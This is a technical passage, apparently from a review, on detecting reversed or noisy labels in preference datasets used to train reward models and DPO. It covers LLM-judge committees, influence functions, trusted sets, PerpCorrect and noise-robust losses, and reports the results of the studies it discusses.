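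*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges also share errors on preference pairs. Its ten judges, all open-weight models, were worth only 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. Diversity among judges is still worth having, but choosing them from different model families or varying the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

### Eight reward models against Anthropic's labels

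Yeh and colleagues' study, first posted in October 2024, is the most informative on a committee's disagreements with human labels. They scored Anthropic-HH with eight public reward models, whose results on RewardBench ranged from 76.9 to 89.0. The weakest scored 50.7 on that benchmark's hard chat questions, about what guessing would achieve. Running the committee takes little compute. Seven of the models could each score the whole dataset within five hours on a single graphics card, and the largest took 20 hours.

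For 7.11% of the pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the label, and agreement was low for another 18.66%. Together these pairs make up about a quarter of the dataset. The ten reward models of Wang and colleagues gave a negative mean gap to a similar share, though not necessarily to the same pairs.

The eight models are also less diverse than they look. Three started from Llama 3 8B and four from Mistral 7B. At least six trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, so some of their agreement comes from learning the same model's judgments.

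To learn what was behind the disagreements, Yeh and colleagues turned to the 160 pairs that members of their laboratory had re-labelled, and identified six sources of unreliable feedback:

1. **Mislabelling.** A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for others. The chosen response claims to be an expert on board games and offers to design one. The rejected response suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.
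2. **Subjective questions without context.** A user who is ill wants entertainment. One response suggests funny videos and the other a meditation app, and the better answer depends on the user.
3. **Different criteria.** A user gives thanks for a pizza recipe. One response offers more recipes, while the other just says to enjoy the pizza. Some annotators value engagement and others brevity.
4. **Different thresholds for the same criterion.** Someone who has moved to a new city wants to meet people. One response offers to connect the user with a service and the other recounts some sociology. A strict annotator calls both useless, and a lenient one finds the first slightly better.
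5. **Harmful suggestions in both responses**, for instance about how to cheat in exams.
6. **Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses.** In one conversation, neither response understands the joke about why Six was afraid of Seven.

The unanimous rule flags a pair as mislabelled when no model agrees with its label. Readers who checked a sample of these pairs judged 64% to be mislabelled. This is a rare direct estimate of the rule's precision, but the sample was small and the result depends on the readers' own standards.

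The 64% figure also gives a rough estimate of recall. If it holds for all pairs where every vote goes against the label, the reversed labels that the unanimous rule catches make up about 4.6% of the dataset. Min and colleagues found error rates of 13% and 33% in their samples, so the rule would find roughly a seventh to a third of the errors. The estimate could be well off, because the samples came from particular parts of Anthropic's data and different people read them, but it seems safe to say that the rule misses most reversed labels.

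Of the pairs for which the readers marked both responses as bad, 39% were due to harmful suggestions, 36% to misinformation or irrelevance, 25% to different criteria and none to mislabelling. A committee may still flag such a pair by a clear majority, because one response can be less bad than the other.

Yeh and colleagues used these findings to design source-aware cleaning, an automatic procedure that corrects data based on the likely source of the problem. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 test prompts. The average score from a separate reward model rose from 5.30 to 7.32. However, swapping every pair with no or low agreement gave 7.40, so distinguishing between sources brought no measurable benefit here. The score also comes from another public reward model, which is likely to give high scores to data that similar models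 have corrected.

### Whether people agree with a unanimous verdict

Ryu and colleagues had their three LLM judges compare 8,093 pairs of corrections and kept only the 59.9% with a unanimous verdict. To check this filter, they had four people judge 100 pairs, 50 with a unanimous verdict and 50 split two to one. The people could also call a pair difficult, and a consensus required at least three of the four to agree.

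| Verdict of the three judges | Pairs | Pairs with a human consensus | Verdict matches the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 50 | 31 (62.0%) | 24 of 31 (77.4%) |
| Split | 50 | 19 (38.0%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The percentages in the last column come from very few pairs. Their 95% intervals are about 60% to 89% and 36% to 77%, so the difference could easily be chance. The difference in how often people reached a consensus has better support (p = 0.027). Unanimity seems to select pairs on which people agree with each other, and so to filter out many near ties. The evidence is weaker that it also makes the verdict more accurate on the remaining pairs.

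The 77.4% also leaves out 19 of the 50 unanimous verdicts, because people reached no consensus on those pairs. People clearly supported 24 of the other 31 and clearly contradicted 7.

Judges face a harder task in an audit than in this test, because a detector uses a verdict only when it contradicts an existing label. Suppose that a unanimous verdict is right 77.4% of the time and a human label 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The verdict is then right and the label wrong in 0.774 × 0.2 = 15.5% of pairs, while the verdict is wrong and the label right in 0.226 × 0.8 = 18.1%. The judges are therefore right in only 46% of disagreements. Because a judge can agree with people quite well and still produce mostly false flags, reading a sample of its flags is a better check than its overall accuracy on a benchmark.

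### Length, style and familiarity

A judge's preference for long answers depends partly on its prompt. Yeh and colleagues told GPT-4o to rate the level of detail, which favours the longer response even when the user wanted a short one. In one pair that they consider mislabelled, a user asks whether kicking a tied-up man in the face would make him fight less. The chosen response rambles about aliens and spaceships, while the rejected one says briefly that it would probably provoke him. They prefer the rejected response partly because it is more concise, even though their prompt favours longer responses.

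Ryu and colleagues tested whether judges favour free rewrites over minimal edits. On pairs with a human consensus, people preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of cases and the judges in 66.7%. This is evidence against a judge bias towards rewrites, but the percentages imply a sample of only 12 pairs.

In the 2,400 pairs of their final training dataset, by contrast, the correction that the judges preferred overall was also the one they had rated as more fluent in 91% of cases, but the more faithful one in only 53%. The lower figure may be harmless, because if both corrections preserve the meaning, a forced choice on faithfulness is close to random. Still, a judge whose verdicts follow fluency so closely is a risky way to detect mislabelled pairs in data where a fluent answer may be false.

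Comparing the flagged pairs with the whole dataset can suggest whether a judge's biases are influencing its flags. If the rejected response is longer in half of all pairs but in 80% of the flagged ones, length is probably influencing the flags. The same check works for bullet points, apologies or a particular model's phrasing. It does not prove a bias, because the annotators may have overlooked some long and careful answers, but it identifies the flags that someone should read first. It cannot detect a bias that annotators and judges share, because the labels and verdicts then agree and no pair is flagged.

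### Judges that have already seen the dataset

According to Yeh and colleagues, five of their eight reward models had Anthropic-HH in their training data, so those five were not really outside judges. A model that has memorised a reversed label votes for it. The unanimous rule flags a pair only when all eight models vote against its label, so one such vote prevents the flag, and contamination lowers recall most under this rule, the strictest. When all eight do vote against a label, the contamination makes that stronger evidence of a mislabel, because five of the models trained on the dataset and still disagreed with it.

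Contamination can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose experimenters reverse 20% of the labels in a public dataset and count how many of the reversals a committee finds. A model that has memorized the original labels will easily flag the reversals, but it will miss the errors that were already in the dataset, which are the ones a developer wants to find.

For their later benchmark, Yeh and Li selected six reward models whose training data did not overlap with the data being checked. Researchers can rule out overlap only when developers publish their training data, which the companies behind commercial LLM judges rarely do. These judges may have trained on public preference datasets, which have been on the internet for years, so a dataset collected after the judge's training is a safer test.

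### Two bad responses and bad prompts

A judge that must choose the better of two harmful responses has no good option. Yeh and Li examined 50 Anthropic-HH pairs that GPT-4o flagged but the committee did not, and 50 that only the committee flagged. Most of these disagreements involved responses of similar quality. They report that when both responses were harmful, GPT-4o kept the recorded label about half the time. They argue that the committee tends to give mixed votes on such pairs and is therefore more likely to remove them.

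That explanation does not follow from their majority rule, which flags a pair only if at least four of six models vote against the label. If the six models voted independently and at random, they would flag a pair in 22 of 64 possible outcomes, or 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge. Mixed votes lead to removal only under a rule that removes pairs because the models disagree. Such a rule would be sensible, but it detects unclear or defective pairs, which should be counted separately from reversed labels.

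A simpler solution is to use absolute scores. If a judge scores two responses 2 and 3 out of 10, the pair belongs in a "both bad" category, regardless of which response is labelled as preferred.

Yeh and Li also read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee's majority had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the product. Some of the flagged labels were correct. The committee had found pairs of low value, but many of them did not have reversed labels.

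### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that cannot answer a specialist question correctly has to choose between responses by how convincing they sound. Adding more judges helps little if none of them can answer the question, and a common misconception can even produce a unanimous vote for the wrong response.

The problem can arise with ordinary subjects. In one pair from Anthropic-HH, the assistant has described a horror film about a family snowed in at an abandoned place, supposedly haunted after a murder-suicide, and the user asks for its name. The chosen response names "Cabin in the Woods" and the rejected one *The Shining*. *The Shining* is much closer to the description because it has a family, snow and an earlier caretaker who killed his family and himself, although it is set in a hotel instead of a cabin. *The Cabin in the Woods* is about a group of students. Yeh and colleagues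 treat the question as subjective, depending on which film the user would like more, but the user asked for the title of the film described. A person or model that does not know the films could easily miss that one answer is better.

Access to sources should help judges evaluate examples more accurately. *Skywork-Reward-V2* added judges that could search the web, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, for its more complex tasks. Where search is not enough, as with an advanced proof or a medical case, it is sensible to let an expert decide whether to flag the example, or to leave it unflagged.

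### Tests with newer judges

The studies by Yeh and colleagues and by Yeh and Li used GPT-4o and reward models that were public in 2024 or 2025. Current judges are much stronger, so the error rates of those models may be out of date. Several tests from 2026 use newer judges, but most don't measure how well they detect reversed human labels.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had two judges, one of them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, assess 990 items from three benchmarks, including 400 from RewardBench. When at least one judge disagreed with the benchmark's label, people decided the case without seeing that label. They also reviewed a control sample of items on which both judges had agreed with the label. This design separates the judges' mistakes from mistakes in the labels, which a plain accuracy score counts together. The control sample can also reveal wrong labels that both judges accepted.

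*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 re-check 45 preference labels for online shopping searches. A panel of models from three families had produced the labels. Claude agreed with 43 of them, and both disagreements were among the 15 pairs on which only one family had given a verdict. One disagreement was over a search for a "christmas scarf", where the choice was between red silk and tartan. Because this check compares models with another model, it would miss errors that they all share.

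Newer judges still differ in how often they find fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three judges to check the same 28,402 responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. The main judge flagged 42.1% of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6%. All three agreed on whether it was more common in preferred or rejected responses. The choice of judge may therefore matter little when comparing groups, but it can change the number of flagged examples by more than a third.

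## Comparing each label with a small trusted set

A trusted set is a small collection of pairs, perhaps 50 or a few hundred, whose labels someone has checked against the guidelines. A detector then looks for training pairs that conflict with the trusted pairs. This method lets the developer choose the standard, whereas reward-gap ranking uses the majority of the dataset as its standard and an outside judge uses its own.

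Comparing labels with a trusted set is particularly useful when most annotators share a bad habit, such as picking the longer response without reading closely. Because their labels are the majority, reward-gap ranking flags the careful annotators' labels. A few dozen checked pairs in which the shorter response is better can reveal the problem.

### The influence score

An influence function estimates what would happen if one training pair counted slightly more: would the model's loss on the trusted set rise or fall? If it would rise, the pair conflicts with the trusted labels. Retraining the reward model with each pair reweighted in turn would settle this directly, but 15,000 pairs would take 15,000 training runs. Calculus gives an approximate answer from a single trained model:

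1. Training ends at a minimum, where the gradient of the average training loss is zero. (The gradient lists how much the loss changes with each of the model's parameters.)
2. Give one pair a small extra weight ε. If g is the gradient of that pair's loss, the total gradient is now εg, so the parameters are no longer at the minimum.
3. The parameters move by some amount Δ until the total gradient is zero again. A small move changes the gradient of the average loss by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves. So HΔ + εg = 0, and Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
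4. The loss on the trusted set changes by its own gradient, t, multiplied by this move. Dividing by ε gives the score:

influence = −t · H⁻¹g

A positive score means that extra weight on the pair would raise the trusted loss, which makes its label suspicious.

A made-up reward model with one parameter, w, illustrates the score. The model's only input is which response is longer. The reward gap is w if the chosen response is the longer one and −w if it is the shorter one. The longer response is the chosen one in about 62% of the training pairs, so training ends at w = 0.5. The trusted set contains one pair, in which the shorter response is better.

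| Training pair | Reward gap | Gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 0.5 | −0.38 | 1.00 |
| Shorter response chosen | −0.5 | 0.62 | −1.65 |

Reward-gap ranking would flag the pairs in the second row, while the influence score flags all the pairs in the first. The influence score flags even pairs whose longer response really was better, because length is this model's only feature. Real reward models have many features, but a trusted set made up entirely of short answers can still bias the scores in the same way.

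The scores also average to zero over the training set, because the gradients of all the training pairs cancel out at the minimum. Some pairs therefore have positive influence even in a perfectly labelled dataset, so a positive sign is not enough to flag a pair. Memorisation can also make a reversed pair's influence too small to notice, because a pair that the model has fitted with a gap of 5 has a gradient weight of only 0.7%. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. This isn't true of large language models, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

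*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a variant that needs no trusted set. Self-influence measures how much the loss on an example would fall if that example were given extra weight in training. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because the rest of the data does not support them, but so do unusual examples with correct labels. In the one-parameter model, self-influence is 0.61 for the majority's pairs and 1.65 for the minority's, so ranking by self-influence would flag the careful annotators' pairs, just as reward-gap ranking does.

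### Making the calculation affordable

Min and colleagues applied influence functions to a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They used Low-Rank Adaptation, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those. The model still had 42 million trained parameters, so the Hessian would have had about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

They avoided building it with DataInf, an approximation that Kwon and colleagues published in 2024. DataInf replaces the Hessian with an average of simple matrices, each made from the gradient v of one training pair, and adds a small constant λ to keep them invertible. It then averages the inverses of these matrices instead of inverting their average, which is not exact but has a short formula:

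H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) × Σ [I − vvᵀ / (λ + v·v)]

The sum runs over all n training pairs, and I is the identity matrix. Putting this into the influence score leaves only dot products between gradients:

influence ≈ −(1/λ) × [t·g − (1/n) × Σ (t·v)(v·g) / (λ + v·v)]

The first term, t·g, measures how much the pair and the trusted set move the parameters in the same direction. The second term gives less weight to agreement along directions that many other training pairs share.

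Storage was the next obstacle, since one gradient takes up 160 MB and 100,000 of them would need 15.6 TB. To compress each gradient, Min and colleagues shuffled its entries, multiplied each one by +1 or −1 at random, divided the result into 65,536 equal bins and summed each bin. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and signs, so the dot products stay approximately right. A compressed gradient takes up 256 KB, so 100,000 of them fit into 24.4 GB.

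For 100,000 training pairs and 1,000 trusted ones, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. Compression hardly changed accuracy in the detection experiments described below, where the areas under the curve were 0.800 and 0.711 with compression and 0.794 and 0.715 without. Trying a different trusted set afterwards takes little compute, because only the trusted pairs need new gradients.

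### Finding injected reversals

Min and colleagues tested the method on two preferences, one for long responses and one for sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. For each test, they drew 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In the length test, they took 20% of the pairs and labelled the longer response as chosen if it wasn't already, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. In the sycophancy test, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how sycophantic each response was, then used the ratings to reverse 4.17% of the labels in favour of sycophancy.

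They matched each trusted set to one of the habits. One set contained 2,629 pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one, and the other contained 171 pairs whose chosen response was the less sycophantic one. The word "trusted" overstates how carefully these labels were checked. They were ordinary crowdworker labels from Anthropic's validation data, filtered by length or by the sycophancy ratings, and nobody had rechecked them.

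The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area is the probability that the detector ranks a random injected reversal above a random other pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and guessing would give about 0.066 for length and 0.042 for sycophancy.

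| Score used for ranking | Length: area | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: area | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the trusted set | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Probability of the recorded label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the trusted pairs | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
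| Distance to a near neighbour in the trusted set | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |

The two distance measures compare the model's internal activations for a training pair with those for the trusted pairs. They use the same trusted sets as the influence score but do much worse, so a method needs both trusted pairs and a way to determine what the model learns from the labels.

Ranking by the probability of the recorded label is the same as ranking by reward gap. The method did poorly here, but the test was unfair because the reward model had trained for four epochs on the labels it was scoring. It may well have memorised many of the reversals, and held-out scores might have done better.

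The influence score measured more than which response was longer, since its area in the length test was 0.80, and a rule based only on length would score lower. Every injected reversal in that test has a longer chosen response, so a rule that flags all such pairs would find every reversal. However, it would also flag roughly 70% of the remaining pairs. Applying the change to 20% of the pairs reversed 6.56% of the labels, which means the shorter response was originally chosen in only about a third of pairs. The length rule's area would therefore be about 0.64.

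Even with an area of 0.80, reviewers would have to read many pairs to find the reversals. To find 80% of the injected reversals in the length test, the detector had to flag 33.6% of the other pairs. About 790 of the 5,500 flagged pairs were injected reversals, a precision of 14%. In the sycophancy test, it had to flag 51.1% of the other pairs, and precision was about 6%. The true precision is probably higher, because some of these other pairs had wrong labels from the start.

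GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also served as detectors. They gave one verdict per pair, so each has a single recall and false positive rate. At the same false positive rate as GPT-4o, the influence score had 5.3% higher recall for length and 14.8% higher recall for sycophancy. The corresponding leads over Gemini were 25.6% for length and 11.9% for sycophancy. Both models saw three example pairs without the bias in question, and giving Gemini up to 50 did not help.

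This comparison may understate what judges can do. The published prompt lists the chosen response first, and if the order never changed, position bias would have affected every verdict in the same way. Both judges are also 2024 models, so at least the small lead over GPT-4o in the length test might disappear against a current model.

### Which pairs are in the trusted set

The comparison needs few enough trusted pairs that an annotator can check them all carefully. When Min and colleagues tried smaller sets, the area, averaged over five trials, stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

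The kind of pair matters much more. Min and colleagues repeated the length test with 145 trusted pairs from HelpSteer2, again choosing pairs whose better response was the shorter one, and the area fell from 0.800 to 0.620. HelpSteer2 has real users' prompts to ChatGPT, from bare keywords to long instructions, and responses from a newer model, whereas Anthropic's data mostly contain plain questions. They point out that 0.620 still beats several of the other detectors, but it beats the probability of the recorded label, which needs no trusted set, by only 0.004.

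With a trusted set of pairs whose chosen response was the longer one, the area fell to 0.202. This is far worse than guessing because the ranking is nearly backwards. The detector rates the injected reversals as helpful and the pairs that favour short answers as harmful. These trusted labels came from the same crowdworkers as the others, and many of them must have been correct, since the longer response is often better. A trusted set can therefore mislead a detector even if every label in it is right. The full validation set, which has both kinds of pair, gave results in between.

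Swapping labels shows the same dependence. After Min and colleagues swapped the 9.84% of pairs with the highest influence in the length test, the retrained reward model matched 64.1% of the labels in the short-answer trusted set, up from 49.9%. A model trained on the original data, without injected reversals, matched only 58.5%. But on the validation pairs that favour the longer response, agreement fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. The swaps moved the model towards the trusted set, whether or not each swapped label was wrong. Across the two sets combined, even the model trained on the original data matched only 49% of the labels, no better than guessing, so this part of the study deserves little weight.

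Min and colleagues also tested the effect of a habit that every annotator shares. They simulated a non-expert who labelled 8,218 HelpSteer2 pairs and an expert who labelled 432. Both used the same human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. The expert's weights penalised verbosity, while all five sets of weights for the non-expert rewarded it. At first the two agreed on about 73% of labels.

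The researchers computed each training pair's influence on the loss for the expert's pairs and split the training set at the median. They then fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the suspicious half from the rest using the ratings, and replaced the non-expert's weights with the classifier's. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, and about 50 expert labels were enough for a good result. Corrections based on the two distance measures reduced agreement. The data had no majority of careful labels for a reward model to learn from, so the improvement must have come from the expert's labels. The experiment was a simulation, however, and real annotators would also differ in how they rate correctness or coherence.

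### Original labels with high influence

Injected reversals follow a rule that the experimenters chose. To test whether the method also detects real mistakes, Min and colleagues returned to the original labels and took the 100 pairs with the highest influence in each dataset. Four people, including two of the study's authors, re-read these alongside 100 random pairs. They did not see the original labels, and the responses appeared in random order. They followed the same instruction as Anthropic's crowdworkers but could also declare a tie.

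| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer trusted set, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 from the same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Less sycophantic trusted set, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100 from the same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one of the flagged pairs, a user asks how long it takes to become a US citizen. The chosen response spends several paragraphs on a confused account of "adjustment of status" and never gives a clear answer. The rejected response explains in two sentences that applicants need five years of residence and a language test, and that the process takes 8 to 12 months.

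These results are good evidence that influence scores find real errors, and they are more convincing because the readers didn't know the original labels. Flagged pairs were mislabelled 3.6 times as often as random pairs in the first dataset, but only 1.7 times as often in the second, where a third of random pairs were mislabelled. About four in ten flagged pairs in both datasets had correct labels, so swapping every flagged pair without reading it would have fixed 47 errors in the first dataset but introduced 38 new ones. The survey covers only about 1.3% of each dataset and provides little evidence about recall.

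### Removing pairs by influence

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) removes harmful pairs instead of correcting them. Its experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, adapted for reward-model training. The conjugate-gradient method estimated H⁻¹t iteratively, without building the Hessian H. Removing 10% of the training examples raised the retrained model's accuracy by 1.5%.

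The gain is small and comes from a single small dataset. The experiment also measured how removing labels affected the reward model, not whether the removed labels were wrong. A correctly labelled pair can hurt accuracy on a small validation set, and a reversed label can do little harm if many similar pairs contradict it.

Gradient similarity is a simpler method that leaves out the Hessian and ranks pairs by t·g alone, which is the first term in the DataInf formula. According to *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, it was better than the full influence score at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones. One plausible reason is that the inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat. Few other pairs counteract a wrong label in those directions, so it can do more damage there. Finding wrong labels depends on the harmful end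 of the ranking, so the full score seems worth the extra computation for that purpose.

### PerpCorrect: training a model on the trusted pairs

Influence functions use the trusted set to examine a reward model that has already trained on the suspect labels. A simpler idea is to train a model on the trusted pairs first and let it judge the others. Fifty pairs teach a model very little, however. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), tackled this by letting the set grow. Their method, PerpCorrect, works as follows:

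1. Train a surrogate, a language model used only for cleaning, on the trusted pairs with DPO.
2. Compute the surrogate's perplexity for both responses of every training pair, each together with the prompt. Perplexity is low when the model finds a text likely, and its logarithm is the average surprise per token. Subtract the log perplexity of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. A high difference is suspicious, because the surrogate finds the rejected response more likely.
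3. Fit two bell curves to the differences, one centred on −m for correct labels and one centred on m for reversed labels. They mirror each other because swapping a pair changes the sign of its difference. The fit also estimates ε, the share of reversed labels.
4. Accept the pairs with the lowest differences as they stand, accept those with the highest differences after swapping them, and train the surrogate on these pairs together with the trusted ones.
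5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a larger accepted set each time. Keep the round in which the two curves overlap least, and swap every pair above the point where they cross.

The accepted set keeps the estimated proportions of correct and reversed labels. If an estimated 20% of the labels in a 10,000-pair dataset are reversed and the accepted set grows by 5% of the dataset each round, the first accepted set has 400 pairs from the low end and 100 swapped pairs from the high end. The second has 800 and 200.

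If both curves have standard deviation σ, they cross at

threshold = (σ² / 2m) × log((1 − ε) / ε)

For ε = 0.2, σ = 1 and m = 1, the threshold is 0.69. If the curves fit perfectly, the detector has 62% recall and about 77% precision. With m = 2, the threshold drops to 0.35, and recall rises to 95% and precision to 96%, which makes the extra rounds worthwhile. Before any training on trusted pairs, the curves coincide, so the differences carry no information about the labels.

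A plainly worded response starts with a lower perplexity than an unusual one, whichever is better. PerpCorrect's difference still includes this effect, so the training has to overcome it. DPO's policy margin removes it by subtracting the starting model's probabilities.

Kong and colleagues reversed 10 to 40% of the labels at random in two datasets, cleaned them and trained models on the result. The table gives reward accuracy, their measure of performance on the test set, for ordinary DPO with and without cleaning:

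| Dataset and model | Labels reversed | DPO | DPO after PerpCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden HH, Llama 2 7B | 10% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Golden HH, Llama 2 7B | 40% | 53.2% | 94.9% |
| OASST1, phi-2 | 10% | 66.9% | 71.3% |
| OASST1, phi-2 | 40% | 52.4% | 68.5% |

The gains with 40% of labels reversed are large. At that level, accuracy on Golden HH rose from 81.4% with 10 trusted pairs to 94.2% with 30, but adding more helped little, with 95.4% at 50 pairs and 96.0% at 200. Cleaning can bring no benefit when fewer labels are wrong. When Kong and colleagues reversed 10% of labels and used a reward model and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, accuracy was 96.4% with cleaning and 96.6% without.

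It is less clear how well PerpCorrect would handle real errors. Accuracies of 95% or more suggest that the pairs in Golden HH are easy to tell apart, so probably few near ties make the two curves overlap. Random reversals also have no pattern for the surrogate to learn, whereas real errors can come from a shared habit, such as favouring long-winded answers. If the trusted pairs don't clearly contradict that habit, pairs that wrongly favour long-winded answers could enter the accepted set in the first round, and from then on hundreds of accepted pairs would outnumber the 50 trusted ones. The surrogate would then be training on its own mistakes, like the reward model that filters its own batches.

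PerpCorrect also takes a lot of compute. Every round scores the whole dataset and retrains the surrogate, which in the experiments was as large as the final model.

### How trusted sets are made

The safest way to make a trusted set is to have people who know the guidelines read pairs from the dataset without seeing the labels, as the readers in Min and colleagues' survey did. The set should leave out near ties and pairs with two bad responses, since neither label would be a reliable standard. The trusted pairs also have to stay out of the training data. If the reward model has memorised them, their gradients are close to zero and give little to compare the other pairs with.

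Filtering existing labels is a cheaper way to build a trusted set. It worked in the length test, even though some of the labels it kept were surely wrong, because random errors shrink the trusted gradient without changing its direction. When the reward gap is near zero, reversing a pair's label roughly flips the sign of its gradient. If 13% of the trusted labels were wrong at random, they would therefore cancel out another 13%, and the trusted gradient would shrink by about a quarter. Systematic errors do change the direction, so a trusted set can still work with some random errors, but not if it contains the systematic error it is meant to detect.

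Filtering by length also requires the developer to suspect a length bias already. A random sample doesn't require any such suspicion, but a small one can miss entire subjects. If 2% of the pairs are about medicine, a random sample of 50 pairs has a 36% chance of including none of them.

Language models can do the checking instead. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) built trusted sets of 256 pairs for TL;DR and 512 for Anthropic-HH. They sampled the TL;DR pairs from every subject category. They then had three language models judge every pair, and swapped the labels that all three judged wrong.

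They used these sets to learn how much weight each pair should get in DPO training, and compared the result with their own method, which uses no trusted labels. The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat those of ordinary DPO:

| Dataset | Labels reversed | With trusted set | Without trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 61.9% | 61.1% |
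| TL;DR | 40% | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| Anthropic-HH | 20% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| Anthropic-HH | 30% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic-HH | 40% | 39.0% | 40.6% |

The trusted set did better in only two of six cases, both by a small margin. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small set may not represent the full range of preferences even if its labels are correct. That is plausible, but wrong labels in the set may also contribute. The unanimous rule can miss many errors, and here it also introduces one whenever all three models wrongly reject a correct label.

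Such a trusted set is also circular, because it should be independent of the suspect labels but consists of those same labels, changed where the models jointly disagreed with them. If annotators and models both favour confident, polished answers, the trusted set does too, and a detector based on it cannot expose the bias. Where the models' preferences differ from the guidelines, the detector spreads those preferences from a few hundred pairs to the whole dataset. In this study, another language model, GPT-5.1, also judged which responses were better, so a preference shared by all these models would have looked like an improvement.

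People can remove this circularity with little effort because the trusted sets are small. They can read every pair where the models' prediction differs from the label, plus a random sample of the rest to look for errors that annotators and models share.

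## Detecting wrong labels while the language model is being trained

The detectors described so far examine the dataset before the final language model trains on it, and most of them need another model to do so. DPO provides evidence with less extra computation, because its loss already requires the policy margin of every pair. A negative margin means that training has so far moved the model towards the rejected response. The policy margin can therefore replace the reward gap, and the training algorithm can weaken, ignore or reverse a suspicious label when it reaches the pair.

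Detecting wrong labels during training adds almost no time. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) timed 110 training steps on eight graphics cards. Ordinary DPO took 378 seconds, and their version, which corrects labels during training, took 377.

### Warm-up and scale

Before the first update, the model being trained is identical to the starting model, so the policy margin of every pair is 0. After a few updates the margins differ, but mostly by chance. Methods that rely on them therefore begin with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, often for about 7% of the updates. When Cho and colleagues removed both the warm-up and a rule that limits corrections to confident cases, the average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than not correcting any labels.

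Margins can become worse evidence of wrong labels with more training. In the first epoch, margins computed just before each update are held-out scores, as with reward models. By the second epoch, the model has already trained on each label once, so its margins may have started to make a reversed label look correct.

The margins also need to be standardised because they grow during training. A fixed threshold of −50, for example, might flag nothing just after the warm-up and a fifth of the dataset at the end. Correction makes the margins grow faster, because it weakens the influence of pairs that the model contradicts, and the remaining pairs push the model in the same direction. Dividing each margin by the current spread of the margins solves this problem.

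A method that subtracts the average margin will treat some pairs as suspicious even if the model agrees with every label in the dataset. Suppose the policy margins have an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 40. If a pair has a margin of 10, the model agrees with its label, but its standardised margin is (10 − 20)/40 = −0.25.

### Losses that assume one error rate

The simplest losses for noisy preferences take a single number, ε, the assumed share of reversed labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its opposite:

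cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label + ε × loss for the opposite label

Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the second term instead and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels are reversed at random with probability ε, the average rDPO loss equals the loss on the correct labels.

Neither cDPO nor rDPO identifies wrong labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) show this in *When Human Preferences Flip* by comparing gradient weights, which measure how strongly a pair moves the model towards its recorded label. If p = sigmoid(β × policy margin) is the model's probability for that label and ε is the assumed share of flipped labels, the weight is 1 − p in DPO, 1 − p − ε in cDPO and 1 − p + ε / (1 − 2ε) in rDPO. For an invented pair with a policy margin of −60 and β = 0.01, p is 35%. With ε = 0.2, the pair's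 weight is 0.65 in DPO, 0.45 in cDPO and 0.98 in rDPO.

rDPO pushes hardest towards labels the model contradicts, but the extra push it adds is the same for every pair. Because most labels are correct, the extra push towards them outweighs the harm from pushing towards wrong ones. This works on average, but adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking of the pairs. The developer also has to know ε in advance.

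### Estimating the reliability of each pair

Other methods estimate something for every pair, which can serve as a suspicion score. R3M, by Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adds a shift to each gap. The shift represents whatever made the annotator choose the recorded response apart from its quality, and a penalty λ on its size keeps most shifts at zero. For a given model, the best shift has a simple formula:

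shift = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − gap)

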